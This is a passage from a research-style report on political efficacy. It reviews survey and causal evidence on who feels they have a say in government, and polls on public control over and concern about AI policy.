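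Pew's closest question to whether people have a say was how many elected officials understand the needs of ordinary people. In the median country, 46% answered few or none. This is an imperfect measure of external efficacy, because an official can understand people's needs and still ignore them, but the Pew and OECD surveys agree where they overlap. In the OECD survey, official indifference is not the most common barrier in Japan, and Pew found people there among the less critical of politicians. Pew also found Indians among the less critical, and Kenyans, Nigerians, South Africans, Latin Americans, Greeks and Americans among the more critical.

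Majorities in 20 of the 25 countries wanted major changes to their political system or complete reform, including 91% of Nigerians and about eight in ten or more in Kenya, South Korea and the United States. Many people who wanted such change doubted it could happen. In Greece, 68% wanted major change but were not confident it was possible, while 15% wanted it and were confident. In the Netherlands and Sweden, about seven in ten thought their system needed minor changes or none.

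When Pew Research Center asked people in earlier surveys what would improve democracy in their country, they most often answered better or different politicians. This fits the OECD finding that people blame officials more than a lack of opportunities. It also suggests many of them would rather be represented well than take part themselves.

The two kinds of efficacy differ widely in Latin America. The OECD's *Trust in government on complex policy issues* (2025) combines answers from ten countries there, four surveyed in 2023 and six in 2025. In these countries, 51% of people felt able to participate in politics, compared with 40% across the OECD, but only 25% felt they had a say. Mexico, at 45%, was the only one of the ten above the OECD average for having a say. Yet on specific questions, Latin Americans expected more of their governments than people elsewhere did. For example, 44% thought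 an unpopular policy would be changed, compared with 37% across the OECD.

In the same study, 16% of Latin Americans gave their government a 0 out of 10 for trust. Only 6% of this group felt they had a say, but 43% felt able to participate, and 77% had taken part in politics in at least one way, partly because voting is compulsory in much of the region. They were also slightly more likely than others to demonstrate, boycott products and post about politics, but 2.8 percentage points less likely to answer a public consultation. These differences are small, but they fit protest researchers' view that people who feel ignored may still act. A consultation may therefore miss some of the most dissatisfied people, even when they are politically active.

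The European Social Survey interviews randomly chosen residents in person, so its samples are better than the OECD's. Its latest complete data, from 2023 and 2024, cover 31 countries, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 data now available* (2025). Fitzgerald (2024), who directs the survey, reports that trust in parliament was highest in Norway, at 6.5 out of 10, followed by Finland and Switzerland at 6.4. Trust in politicians was lowest in Croatia, at 2. As Ruth's case shows, though, trust is not the same as having a say.

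Efficacy may also depend on the level of government. Ipsos' *Democracy tracker* (2025) asked people in eight European countries and the United States how well various institutions represent their views. In most of these countries, more people felt well represented by local government than by national government. In the OECD survey, more people trust local government (46%) than national government (40%). Of the factors in the OECD's model, believing one could voice an opinion on a local decision has the strongest positive association with trust in local government. A planning board deciding on a data centre may therefore start with more goodwill than a national ministry drafting an AI law.

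### A say in science and technology

Nearly all of these questions are about government in general. People may feel differently about technical subjects, where they might prefer to leave decisions to experts. The OECD's closest question is whether the government would regulate new technologies appropriately, which measures confidence in the government's competence rather than whether people feel they have a say.

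*Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries* (Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer. It reports a survey of 71,922 people, including many in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most people trusted scientists, and 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public, but only 42% thought scientists pay attention to other people's views. This pattern resembles Ruth's view of her regulator as competent but not interested in what she thinks.

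About half of the respondents (52%) wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, so many people apparently want experts to have more influence and also to listen better. The survey doesn't show that the public wants to control science, or that people who want to hear from scientists also want to share in their decisions. To find out how many people want that, a survey would have to ask them to choose between being informed, being consulted and having a vote, and tell them how much time each would take.

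## Studies of what raises efficacy and whether it leads to participation

Surveys like the OECD's show who feels they have a say, but not why. Researchers have also tried to explain efficacy by comparing people who are alike except in one respect or by following the same people over time. Their findings are mostly consistent on which people have more efficacy, but much less so on what causes it and how far it leads people to take part.

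### Education, income and gender

*Who Feels They Can Understand and Have an Impact on Political Processes?* (Oser, Feitosa and Dassonneville, 2023) uses surveys from 46 countries between 1996 and 2016. People with more education or higher incomes scored higher on both internal and external efficacy. Women scored lower than men on internal efficacy, but not on external efficacy.

Karp and Banducci (2008), in *Political Efficacy and Participation in Twenty-Seven Democracies*, combined national election surveys that asked people whether who they vote for can make a difference to what happens, which is one aspect of external efficacy. The most educated people had 23% higher odds of giving the most confident answer than the least educated. For example, if 40% of the least educated gave that answer, about 45% of the most educated would.

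That is a small difference. In the same data, the odds of voting were three times as high for the most educated people as for less educated people who were equally sure that votes matter. Most of the link between education and turnout must therefore come from something else, such as the civic skills that Brady and colleagues described.

Neither study shows that education causes efficacy. Children of educated parents tend to stay in school longer, and they probably also hear more talk about politics at home. Education may also raise efficacy partly by getting people into jobs where others listen to them. In that case, an extra year of university for everyone would not raise everyone's efficacy, because the number of those jobs is limited.

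The link between income and efficacy is also only a correlation, and low earners may be right that they have less of a say. Oser and colleagues start from research showing that democracies represent some groups' preferences better than others'. If that is why poorer people feel less influential, a campaign to make them feel more influential would only make their beliefs less accurate.

The gender gap is easier to interpret because it appears in internal efficacy but not in external efficacy. Karp and Banducci also found women and men about equally likely to think that votes make a difference. Women seem to view the system much as men do but to rate their own competence lower than men rate theirs. Since internal efficacy is a self-assessment, women may be underrating themselves, men may be overrating themselves, or both.

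Oser and colleagues also found that women feel they have more of a say in countries with more women in elected office. Seeing women in power may cause this, but countries that elect many women probably also differ in how they treat women generally, and a comparison between countries can't easily separate the two explanations.

### Experience of politics and the state

Political interest is correlated with efficacy in nearly every survey, but it is hard to say which produces the other. The best evidence on something close to interest, following public affairs in the media, comes from Gastil and Xenos (2010), *Of Attitudes and Engagement*. They surveyed people reporting for jury duty in King County, Washington, in 2004, and again after that November's elections. People who followed public affairs more closely in the first survey had higher internal efficacy in the second, by 0.24 standard deviations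 for each standard deviation of media use. Because this estimate accounts for people's initial efficacy, it is better evidence of cause than a single survey, though weaker than an experiment.

Liking a particular party was the strongest predictor in Karp and Banducci's study. The odds of being fully convinced that votes matter were about 4.5 times as high for people who rated their favourite party 10 out of 10 as for people who rated no party above 0. Karp and Banducci think that liking a party raises efficacy, rather than the reverse. They argue that if efficacy made people like parties, people with high efficacy should like parties in general, but they hardly do. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who thinks votes matter also has more reason to work out which party she prefers.

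Voting for the winning side matters mainly for external efficacy, as the OECD's comparison of governing-party voters with everyone else suggested. Gastil and Xenos found a hint of the same pattern over time. Their respondents' external efficacy fell slightly over the 2004 election, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while their internal efficacy stayed the same. King County had voted heavily for John Kerry, who lost the presidency. The analysis controlled for how partisan people were but not for which side they were on, so it can't show that Kerry's supporters account for the fall.

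People also learn what government is like from the parts of it they deal with. In the 1990s the political scientist Joe Soss interviewed Americans receiving two kinds of benefit. Those on cash aid for poor families depended heavily on caseworkers' judgement, and many concluded that government in general did not listen to people like them. Most of those on disability insurance did not draw that conclusion. The two groups differ in other ways, but among parents on cash aid, Soss also found more positive views in those whose children attended Head Start, a preschool programme that parents help run. His work makes a causal effect plausible but does not measure its size.

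The evidence on membership of associations is mixed. Some studies suggest that membership raises external efficacy, particularly in groups organised around an issue. Members seem to gain some lasting skills and confidence, but part of the effect seems to come from things like hearing more about politics at meetings, and that part may fade when people leave. Gastil and Xenos, however, found no detectable effect of group involvement on either kind of efficacy. This may be because they counted cultural and community groups together, and a choir probably teaches its members less about how a council makes decisions than a tenants' association does. Their measure of group involvement was also rather unreliable.

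The strongest evidence on civic education concerns voting, not efficacy. Democracy Prep, a network of American charter schools with an explicitly civic mission, admits pupils by lottery, so researchers can fairly compare applicants who got in with those who didn't. Brian Gill and colleagues reported in 2020 that attending raised voting rates by about 12 percentage points. This is a causal effect, but of the entire school, so it is unclear from this result whether pupils voted because they felt more competent, because they had formed a habit, or because the school had helped them register.

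### Separating countries from the people in them

Electoral systems, inequality and corruption affect a whole country at once, so studying them takes a different method. Researchers usually use a multilevel model, which in its simplest form is

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cz* + *u* + *e*

where *y* is a person's efficacy, *a* is a starting level common to everyone, *x* is a trait of the person, such as education, and *z* is a trait of the country, such as how poorly its parties' seats match their votes. The numbers *b* and *c* are the effects to be estimated. The term *u* stands for everything else that makes efficacy higher or lower throughout a country, and *e* for everything else particular to the person.

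An ordinary regression leaves out *u*. It treats 1,250 Canadians as 1,250 separate tests of Canada's electoral system, when they are only one test. Suppose that 5% of the variation in efficacy lies between countries and that each country contributes 1,250 people. The ordinary method would then understate the uncertainty about *c* by a factor of about eight, and a coincidence could easily look like a firm finding. The multilevel model can estimate the effect of education from all of the roughly 45,000 respondents in Karp and Banducci's data, but it can estimate the effect of an electoral system from only 27 countries.

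In the raw data, 43% of people were fully convinced that votes matter in countries with proportional representation, where parties win seats roughly in line with their votes. The figure was 31% in countries such as Britain and Australia, where each district elects the candidate with the most votes or a majority. Supporters of small parties account for some of the difference. In these countries, they were 15 percentage points less likely than supporters of large parties to be fully convinced, compared with 8 points under proportional representation.

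The multilevel model supports this explanation. Karp and Banducci found that efficacy was lower where seats matched votes less well, and that the difference was greater for supporters of small parties. But the model also showed a disadvantage of proportional representation, because the odds of being fully convinced that votes matter were one-third lower for each additional party in the governing coalition. Voters may reasonably feel that party leaders choose the government once the election is over. When the system's direct effects on turnout are included, the model gives a typical citizen a 65% chance of voting in a British-style system, 63% in a Dutch-style system with many parties and broad coalitions, and 76% in a Norwegian-style system with proportional representation but a single party in government.

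With so few countries, one unusual case can change the result. Switzerland has broad coalitions and low turnout. When Karp and Banducci accounted for it separately in a model without efficacy, the link between coalitions and turnout was no longer statistically significant. Switzerland also had the largest share of people in the OECD survey who felt they had a say. Both findings can be right because a country can score low on one form of external efficacy and high on another. Swiss elections rarely change who governs, but Swiss citizens also vote directly on policy.

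A change within one country is better evidence of cause than a comparison between countries. New Zealand replaced its British-style electoral system with a proportional one in 1996. Karp and Banducci cite research showing that efficacy and participation then shifted more among supporters of small parties than among other voters, as the theory predicts. Most other changes in the country during that period should have affected supporters of large parties as well.

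An analysis of European Social Survey data from 2014 to 2018 tested whether external efficacy fell where inequality rose in 22 European countries, controlling for all lasting differences between them. When the ratio between the income shares of the richest and poorest fifths of the population rose by one, as it did in Lithuania in those years, external efficacy fell by about 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimates were similar for left-wing respondents and everyone else, which suggests that people were reacting to a sense that the rich had gained influence, and not just to an economic outcome they disliked.

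This result has a weakness, however, because the European Social Survey switched to five labelled answers during the same period. The analysis stretched those answers to fit the old scale and corrected for changes common to all countries. But if people in some countries reacted differently to the new answers, part of the apparent fall in efficacy could come from the change in the questionnaire.

Much of the research on corruption concerns trust in government or support for democracy, so corruption's effect on efficacy is less certain. Corruption should lower external efficacy, since people who think officials take bribes have little reason to think those officials listen to people who don't bribe them. But corrupt countries also tend to be poorer and more unequal, and a comparison of a few dozen countries can't easily separate the effects of corruption, poverty and inequality.

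### How strongly efficacy goes with taking part

Pew Research Center (2014) asked people in 21 countries which political activities they had taken part in. With education, income, age and gender held equal, people with high efficacy had done an average of 0.15 more activities than others. By comparison, people with at least a secondary education had done 0.18 more than those with less education, and men had done 0.12 more than women.

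The broadest estimate comes from a 2022 meta-analysis that pooled 184 estimates from 48 studies, with 51,860 respondents in 28 countries. The pooled correlation between efficacy and participation is 0.135, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The estimates come from models that controlled for other traits, so this is roughly what efficacy adds beyond those traits.

A correlation of this size means that efficacy accounts for about 2% of the differences in how much people take part. If we divided people into two equal groups by efficacy, about 54% of the higher group would take part more than the typical person, compared with about 46% of the lower group.

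The same relationship looks much stronger when it is presented in other ways. In Karp and Banducci's model, a typical citizen in a British-style system has a 52% chance of voting if she is sure that votes make no difference, and a 71% chance if she is sure that they do. Where voting is compulsory, as in Belgium, her chance rises from 79% to 90%. These figures compare the two ends of the scale, whereas most people are closer to the middle. The relationship is probably also stronger because the question is specifically about votes, since a question about politics in general predicts any particular act less precisely.

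The meta-analysis tested whether efficacy matters less for online participation than for offline participation. The correlation was 0.123 online and 0.146 offline, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The correlation also did not change noticeably between 2000 and 2016. There were good reasons to expect a weaker correlation online. Signing an online petition takes almost no effort, so under the calculus of participation, people might sign even if they thought it had almost no chance of working. Critics of "clicktivism" also suspected that people post about politics to vent frustration.

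One explanation is that confident people use whatever channels are available. Other research finds that online activity tends to add to offline activity instead of replacing it, so many of the same people are counted in both. "Online participation" also includes acts that take real thought, such as emailing an official, so Rivera, Fierro and colleagues divide online activity in Chile into several types in *How different patterns of online participation reflect internal, external, and online efficacy*. An average across types could obscure the difference between a weak link with efficacy for posting and a strong one for contacting officials.

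The link between efficacy and offline participation was weaker in countries with cleaner elections, freer expression and stronger civil society, perhaps because people with less confidence also take part where doing so is easy and safe. But this pattern did not appear in a smaller set of 45 simple correlations, so it may not be reliable. About half of the studies were American. There were also signs that weak results on offline participation were less likely to be published, so the true correlation may be a little lower.

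*Powerless in the digital age?* (2023) reviewed 193 studies of digital media use for any purpose, not just participation. It found that people who use digital media more tend to score higher on both kinds of efficacy, with a larger association for internal efficacy. It proposes a loop in which online information makes people feel informed, which leads them to take part online.

Gastil and Xenos's findings in King County fit the difference between the two kinds of efficacy. Following the news there predicted later internal efficacy but had no detectable effect on external efficacy. Reading about politics can make people feel that they understand it, but it doesn't make officials respond to them, and sometimes people read that officials haven't responded to others.

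### Which comes first

Only eight of the 48 studies in the meta-analysis followed people over time, so most of the pooled correlation could reflect efficacy leading to participation or participation raising efficacy. Taking part might raise efficacy because, for instance, people learn how a council works by attending its meetings. People might also infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as the psychologist Daryl Bem argued, so someone who notices that she keeps going to meetings may conclude that she thinks they are worthwhile.

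Panel studies, which survey the same people more than once, can help show whether efficacy leads to participation, participation raises efficacy, or both. Researchers compare people who were equally active at first to see whether those with more efficacy became more active. They also compare people who started with equal efficacy to see whether the more active ones gained more of it.

In 1985, Steven Finkel used American data to study whether efficacy leads to participation or the reverse. According to Gastil and Xenos, he found that internal efficacy led to participation but not the other way round, while external efficacy and participation each increased the other. The effects were small. A 1992 study of Australian data by Karen Stenner-Day and Mark Fischle found nearly the opposite, with conventional participation raising internal efficacy but having no effect on external efficacy.

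The form of participation may explain some of the disagreement. *The Effects of Participation on Political Efficacy and Political Support* (Finkel, 1987) used a West German panel from the mid-1970s and found that campaigning affected people's sense of efficacy, while voting increased their support for the political system. Peaceful protest had little effect on either. Campaigners spend weeks talking to voters and party workers, so they have more chance to learn about their own abilities than people who only vote.

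Gastil and Xenos tested more activities than the earlier studies and checked voting against official records, so they didn't have to rely on people's claims to have voted. The table shows their results for internal efficacy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship.

| Activity | Correlation with internal efficacy at the first survey | Effect of efficacy on later activity | Effect of activity on later efficacy |
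|---|---|---|---|
| Political action, such as campaigning | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Following public affairs in the media | 0.47 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Talking about politics and the community | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Involvement in groups | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Voting | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Of the effects over time, only 0.07, 0.24 and 0.09 are statistically distinguishable from zero. Internal efficacy did lead to political action, but the effect is about a fifth of the correlation in the first survey. News use and conversation seem to have produced internal efficacy. A researcher with only the first survey would probably have assumed the reverse, as Gastil and Xenos did in their initial model, which allowed internal efficacy to affect media use but not the other way round. That model showed a strong effect of efficacy on media use, which disappeared once they allowed effects in both directions.

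The effect of 0.07 may underestimate what efficacy does over a lifetime. The two surveys took place less than a year apart, and people who were active in the spring were mostly still active in November, which left little change to explain. Small effects could add up over many years. Voting was also very common in this group, with average turnout of 84% in the 2004 elections, so efficacy had little room to raise it.

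External efficacy did not predict increased participation, and political action slightly lowered external efficacy, by 0.07. Gastil and Xenos suggest that politics may depend on, and reinforce, a degree of scepticism about institutions. A simpler possibility is that people who had campaigned for Kerry were more disappointed than those who had only voted for him. Finkel's American data showed participation raising external efficacy, so the effect may depend on the outcome of the participation. Averaging the experiences of a volunteer whose candidate wins and a resident whose objection the council ignores can easily produce an effect close to zero.

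Panel studies can't rule out long-standing causes, such as an outgoing personality or parents who discussed politics. Comparing identical twins helps address this, because they share their genes and usually their upbringing. If efficacy makes people participate, the twin with more of it should participate more. In *The relationship between political attitudes and political participation*, Weinschenk, Dawes and colleagues (2021) compared twins in the United States, Sweden, Germany and Denmark. They concluded that genes and family background account for a large part of the link between participation and political attitudes, including efficacy, interest and knowledge.

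The twin method may underestimate the effect of efficacy. Twins tend to give similar answers, so random error makes up a larger share of the small differences between them, which makes any real effect look smaller. Twins also influence each other. If a twin with higher efficacy persuades the other to come to a protest, both take part, and the comparison misses the effect of her efficacy. Still, the twin and panel studies both support the conclusion that efficacy probably makes people somewhat more likely to take part, but by less than the already modest correlations suggest.

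### What should carry over to a technical subject

Most of this research is about elections and government in general. The predictors of internal efficacy seem the most likely to apply to AI, because internal efficacy is about whether people think they can understand what is going on. The gaps by education and gender could well be larger for AI than for ordinary politics, where people feel entitled to an opinion without training. The kind of education may also matter more than the amount. Ruth, the retired electrical engineer, would probably be more confident about commenting on a rule for AI in power grids than a judge would, even though the judge knows far more about how rules work.

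If the result from King County holds here, people who read more news about AI should also come to feel more competent to discuss it. They would not become better informed if the coverage is poor, and they may not become any more confident that anyone will listen.

The predictors of external efficacy are much less certain. Supporters of the winning party feel they have more of a say because their side now governs, but an election doesn't replace a regulator's staff or directly change who runs an AI company. A proportional electoral system may make people surer that their vote counts but no surer that they can influence a technical standard. The effect of winning might be stronger where parties take opposing positions on AI and absent where they don't.

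Experience with public services could matter more for political efficacy as agencies use AI to make decisions. A claimant who gets an automated refusal and can't find a person to reconsider it may draw the same conclusion about government that Soss heard from people on cash aid. No study described here has tested this. Nor has any tested whether people feel more influential when they belong to a union or professional body that takes up AI as an issue.

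It is also unclear whether general efficacy would predict who takes part in decisions about AI. Gastil and Xenos cite Michael Morrell, who distinguishes people's confidence in a specific situation from their general confidence in politics, and argues that deliberation can raise situation-specific confidence. The standard questions could miss that change. Researchers could ask the same people how much say they think they have in government and over AI policy, then see which answer better predicts who responds to a later consultation on an AI rule.

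## Surveys of whether people feel they have a say over AI

Pollsters often ask about AI, but they rarely ask whether people think they can influence what governments do about it. The closest questions cover how much control people feel they have over AI in their own lives, whether they think decisions about AI reflect their views, or whether they expect regulators to do a good job. Most of the answers are discouraging, but none of these questions measures whether people feel able to influence AI policy.

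### Control, representation and confidence in regulators

The main figures come from four surveys. For the Pew Research Center report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked about personal control. For *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, working with the Alan Turing Institute, asked people in Britain about representation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, and the OECD asked about confidence in regulators.

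| What the question measures | Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in one's own life | Kennedy and colleagues: 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | How much control people think they have in whether AI "is used in their lives" | 57% not too much or none, 30% some, 13% a great deal or quite a bit |
| Wish for more control | The same survey | Whether people would like more control over how AI "is used in their lives" | 61% want more, 17% are comfortable, 21% not sure |
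| Representation | Ada Lovelace Institute: 3,513 UK residents, October–November 2024 | How far people feel that current decisions about AI, and how it affects their lives, represent their views and values | 50% do not feel represented, 27% do |
| Confidence in regulators | Gottfried and colleagues: 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How confident people are in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively | 67% not too much or not at all |
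| Confidence in regulators | OECD: about 2,000 adults in each of 33 countries, autumn 2025 | How likely the national government is to regulate new technologies, "for example artificial intelligence", appropriately | 42% likely |

The American and British surveys have better samples than the OECD's because they drew on panels that recruit people at random, while most of the OECD's samples consist of online volunteers. Many people invited to the random panels still refuse to join or later drop out. When those people are counted, the response rate in Pew's 2025 survey was 3%.

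Pew's control question covers very different situations. A person might answer "none" because her search engine puts an AI summary above the results, or because her insurer uses AI to set her premium. A setting to turn off the summaries would solve the first problem, but solving the second might require a law. The 61% who want more control, up from 55% in 2024, therefore include some people who want better regulation and others who would be satisfied if they could turn AI features off.

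The British question is closer to politics, but being represented is different from having influence. Ruth, the retired engineer, would feel represented if ministers happened to share her views on AI, even if they had never heard of her. The question also doesn't specify whose decisions it covers, so respondents could be thinking of Parliament, a regulator or a company in California.

The OECD's question asks whether the government would help businesses and citizens use a new technology responsibly if it "became available". This wording is hypothetical, but AI had been available for years by autumn 2025. The question also assumes that responsible use is the goal, so someone who would rather not have the technology at all may not know how to answer.

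Even so, the OECD's figures help show why surveys should ask about these beliefs separately. In the same survey, 42% of people thought the government would regulate new technologies appropriately, but only 31% felt they had a say in what government does. So at least 11% expected good regulation without feeling they had a say. The true figure is probably higher, because some people who feel they have a say will also think the government is bad at regulating technology.

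People are slightly more confident about technology than about some other long-term problems. The OECD found that 38% were confident that their country would reduce its greenhouse gas emissions over the next ten years, and 34% were confident that their government balances the interests of current and future generations. The low figure for technology may have little to do with AI.

### The question that is missing

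The Ada Lovelace Institute came closest to asking people directly whether they feel they have a say over AI, in a poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an article by one of the institute's associate directors, reports that older people, people without higher education and people with little confidence in their digital skills feel less able than others to shape how AI is governed. These groups are also the most likely to expect AI to affect them badly.

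Parker gives no percentages for this finding, so its size is unclear. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, a trade press report on the same poll, adds that the public feel "disenfranchised and excluded" from decisions about AI, again without a figure. Both articles do report that 84% are concerned that the government will put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI. This concern is about whom the government listens to, which is part of external efficacy, but people could share it and still think that enough public pressure would change the outcome.

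The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) mostly covers control at work. It reports that 86% of business owners and executives think their business should make it a priority to have full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models it uses. It gives no result on influence over AI policy. The headline of Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development*, about a September 2026 poll of US voters, indicates that people want a say but not whether they feel they have one.

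No repeated cross-national survey appears to measure how able people feel to influence AI policy. Nobody can say whether Danes feel more able to influence AI law than Mexicans do, or whether that feeling has changed in any country as the technology improved.

Surveys could fill this gap cheaply by adding "about AI" to the end of the standard question on whether the political system lets people like you have a say in what the government does. A second version could ask whether people have a say in what AI companies do. Pollsters would also have to repeat the questions regularly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows one way to do this. It put its core AI questions to about 1,300 US adults in early 2026 and to a similar number that summer, and splits the answers by party, age and use of AI.

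### Party

In 2025, nearly equal shares of US Republicans (58%) and Democrats (56%) felt they had little or no control over AI in their own lives.

Confidence in regulators differs greatly by party, and the direction of the difference has reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, after a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one, Gottfried and colleagues found that the figures were 61% and 74%. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67% because the parties moved in opposite directions.

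This resembles the effect of winning on external efficacy, where supporters of a governing party feel they have more of a say. People's answers about AI regulation probably depend largely on their opinion of whoever is in office. If so, the difference between the parties could reverse again after the next change of president, even if the rules stay the same.

Confidence in companies also split along party lines. In 2024, about six in ten people in each party had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans. Elections don't decide who runs these companies, but people may now associate the AI industry with the administration.

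### Age, education, knowledge and use

In Pew's data, age is the strongest predictor of how much control people feel they have. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 74% feel they have little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, compared with 42% of those under 30. Older people in the British survey are also more likely to feel unrepresented (57% of those aged 65 to 74, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 24).

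Americans with postgraduate degrees are more than twice as likely as those with no more than a high school diploma to interact with AI several times a day, yet they feel slightly less control over it. Some 62% feel they have little or no control, compared with 54%. This doesn't fit the idea that young people feel more control because they use AI more and because choosing to open a chatbot makes using AI feel like a choice.

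Highly educated people may notice more of the AI around them, since many uses are easy to miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 93% of people in the UK had heard of driverless cars but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Someone who has never heard of such a system is unlikely to feel powerless over it. Teaching people where organisations use AI could therefore make them feel less in control even if their actual control stays the same, or increases because they learn how to appeal.

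Education seems to have the opposite relationship with the belief that one can shape AI policy. In the UK poll, people without higher education were among those who felt least able to do so. The contrast would make sense if graduates notice more AI and know more ways to complain about it. It is tentative, because the two findings come from different countries and different questions, but it is the best available sign that a sense of control in one's own life is a poor proxy for efficacy over AI policy.

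Race and gender don't follow the usual pattern for political efficacy. Women tend to rate their political competence lower than men do, yet in Pew's data 57% of each feel they have little or no control over AI in their lives. White Americans (63%) are more likely to feel this way than Black (45%), Hispanic (47%) or Asian Americans (40%). This may be partly because White Americans are older on average, but Pew's figures don't separate the effects of age and race.

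People who use AI more often tend to be less concerned about it. Among Americans who interact with AI several times a day or more, 42% are more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 62% of those who interact with it less than several times a week. This may be because using AI reassures people, but people who dislike AI also avoid it.

Knowledge has no consistent effect on attitudes to AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, concludes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic. In the British survey, for most of the eight uses of AI, people who had heard of the use were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns, even after controlling for age, income and other traits. But graduates were less likely than others to think so for most of the uses. Low earners were also less positive,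 which the institute thinks may be because AI could make decisions about their loans and welfare benefits.

These models predict whether people like AI, which doesn't show whether they feel they have a say over it. According to GovAI, people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons. They may trust the people in charge, or expect to get richer, without thinking they could influence either.

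Trust is low almost everywhere researchers have looked. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* finds broad support for regulation in the United States and Britain but little trust in either companies or governments to do it well on their own. The British survey suggests that some people might trust an oversight body that involves citizens. In Northern Ireland, 48% thought an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement should be among those most responsible for the safe use of AI, a higher share than in the other UK nations, though the Northern Ireland sample was small.

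### Confidence in using AI

Researchers sometimes use "efficacy" in a sense that has little to do with politics. In a study published in December 2023, Fanjue Liu and three colleagues defined "AI efficacy" as a person's belief in their ability to use and interact with AI effectively. They analysed 1,252 responses to a national online survey. The University of Florida's *Empowering Citizens in the Age of AI* summarises the study.

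The study used a five-step model in which people start with certain predispositions, encounter information such as news about AI, think it through by discussing it with others, become more AI-literate as a result, and finally form a view on AI policy. Liu's group wanted to know whether confidence in using AI changes how strongly these steps are linked. If it does, a confident user might argue about a news story with friends and learn something, while a less confident user might only read the same story.

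One study found that people with more confidence were more likely to discuss AI, become more literate about it and support AI policies. According to a university summary of the study, efforts to make people more confident and literate could significantly affect support for AI governance.

The data don't fully support that recommendation. People who often talk about AI may become confident through those conversations, much as following the news seemed to produce internal efficacy in King County. But an interest in technology could also lead people both to talk about AI and to feel confident.

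The larger problem is that the study measures confidence in using AI, not whether people feel they have a say over it. A teenager who uses a chatbot for everything has high AI efficacy, but he can't vote and may not know that his country has a regulator. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot might still know exactly how to object to a draft rule. The nearest equivalent of internal efficacy would be understanding AI policy, and a person can write good prompts without knowing who is liable when an automated system wrongly refuses someone a loan.

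Confidence in using AI also doesn't indicate whether officials would listen. Support for a policy is an opinion, which takes no time or effort, so the study can't show whether confident users would answer a consultation. Training in AI tools may be worthwhile, but there is little reason to expect it to make people feel they have a say in how governments regulate those tools.

### High concern, unknown efficacy

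Pollsters have often measured concern about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which found that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only 27% thought AI was moving at about the right pace and 8% thought it was moving too slowly.

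The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week earlier, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It also found that 30% of respondents wanted AI companies in the United States to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Most respondents (86%) supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

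These are very large majorities, but concern has not risen steadily. Kennedy and colleagues report that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center (2026) found it at 52% again in June 2026. The share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly has also hardly changed recently, and was 63% in February 2026. If participation has grown since 2023, it probably isn't mainly because more people are concerned, though those who are concerned may have become more worried.

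None of these polls shows how many people who are concerned about AI think they could do anything about it. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job and has thought about whether machines might turn on people. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," he said. In Witte's model of fear, people give up when they see, as Theusch does, a serious threat that is likely to affect them and no action that would help. The same article quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who is angry at the president for leaving companies unregulated. Protest researchers would expect someone like her to act even if she doubted it would work, but a poll that asked only about concern would count her and Theusch the same way.

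Combining polls gives a rough idea of how common Theusch's position might be. If 73% of Americans worry about human survival and 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, at least 40% must fall into both groups (73 + 67 − 100), assuming neither figure changed much between February and September. But lacking confidence in regulators is different from feeling powerless. Some of that 40% may think the government will regulate AI properly only if people like them force it to, which is a good reason to take part.

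Differences by age suggest that the people who worry most about AI are not necessarily those who feel least in control of it. Older Americans feel the least control over AI in their lives, but in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried than those 60 and older. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. On Pew's question about daily life, however, older people were more concerned in 2025.

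### Who says they would act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for the people most likely to take civic action on AI. In June 2025, they surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They openly aim to build public pressure for stricter AI policy.

Respondents answered fifteen questions by placing themselves between two opposing statements. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together and used a statistical method to sort people into twenty groups with similar views. They picked out five groups that were more inclined to take civic action and were either unusually concerned about some aspect of AI or thought it would affect their jobs. The paper describes two of these groups in detail.

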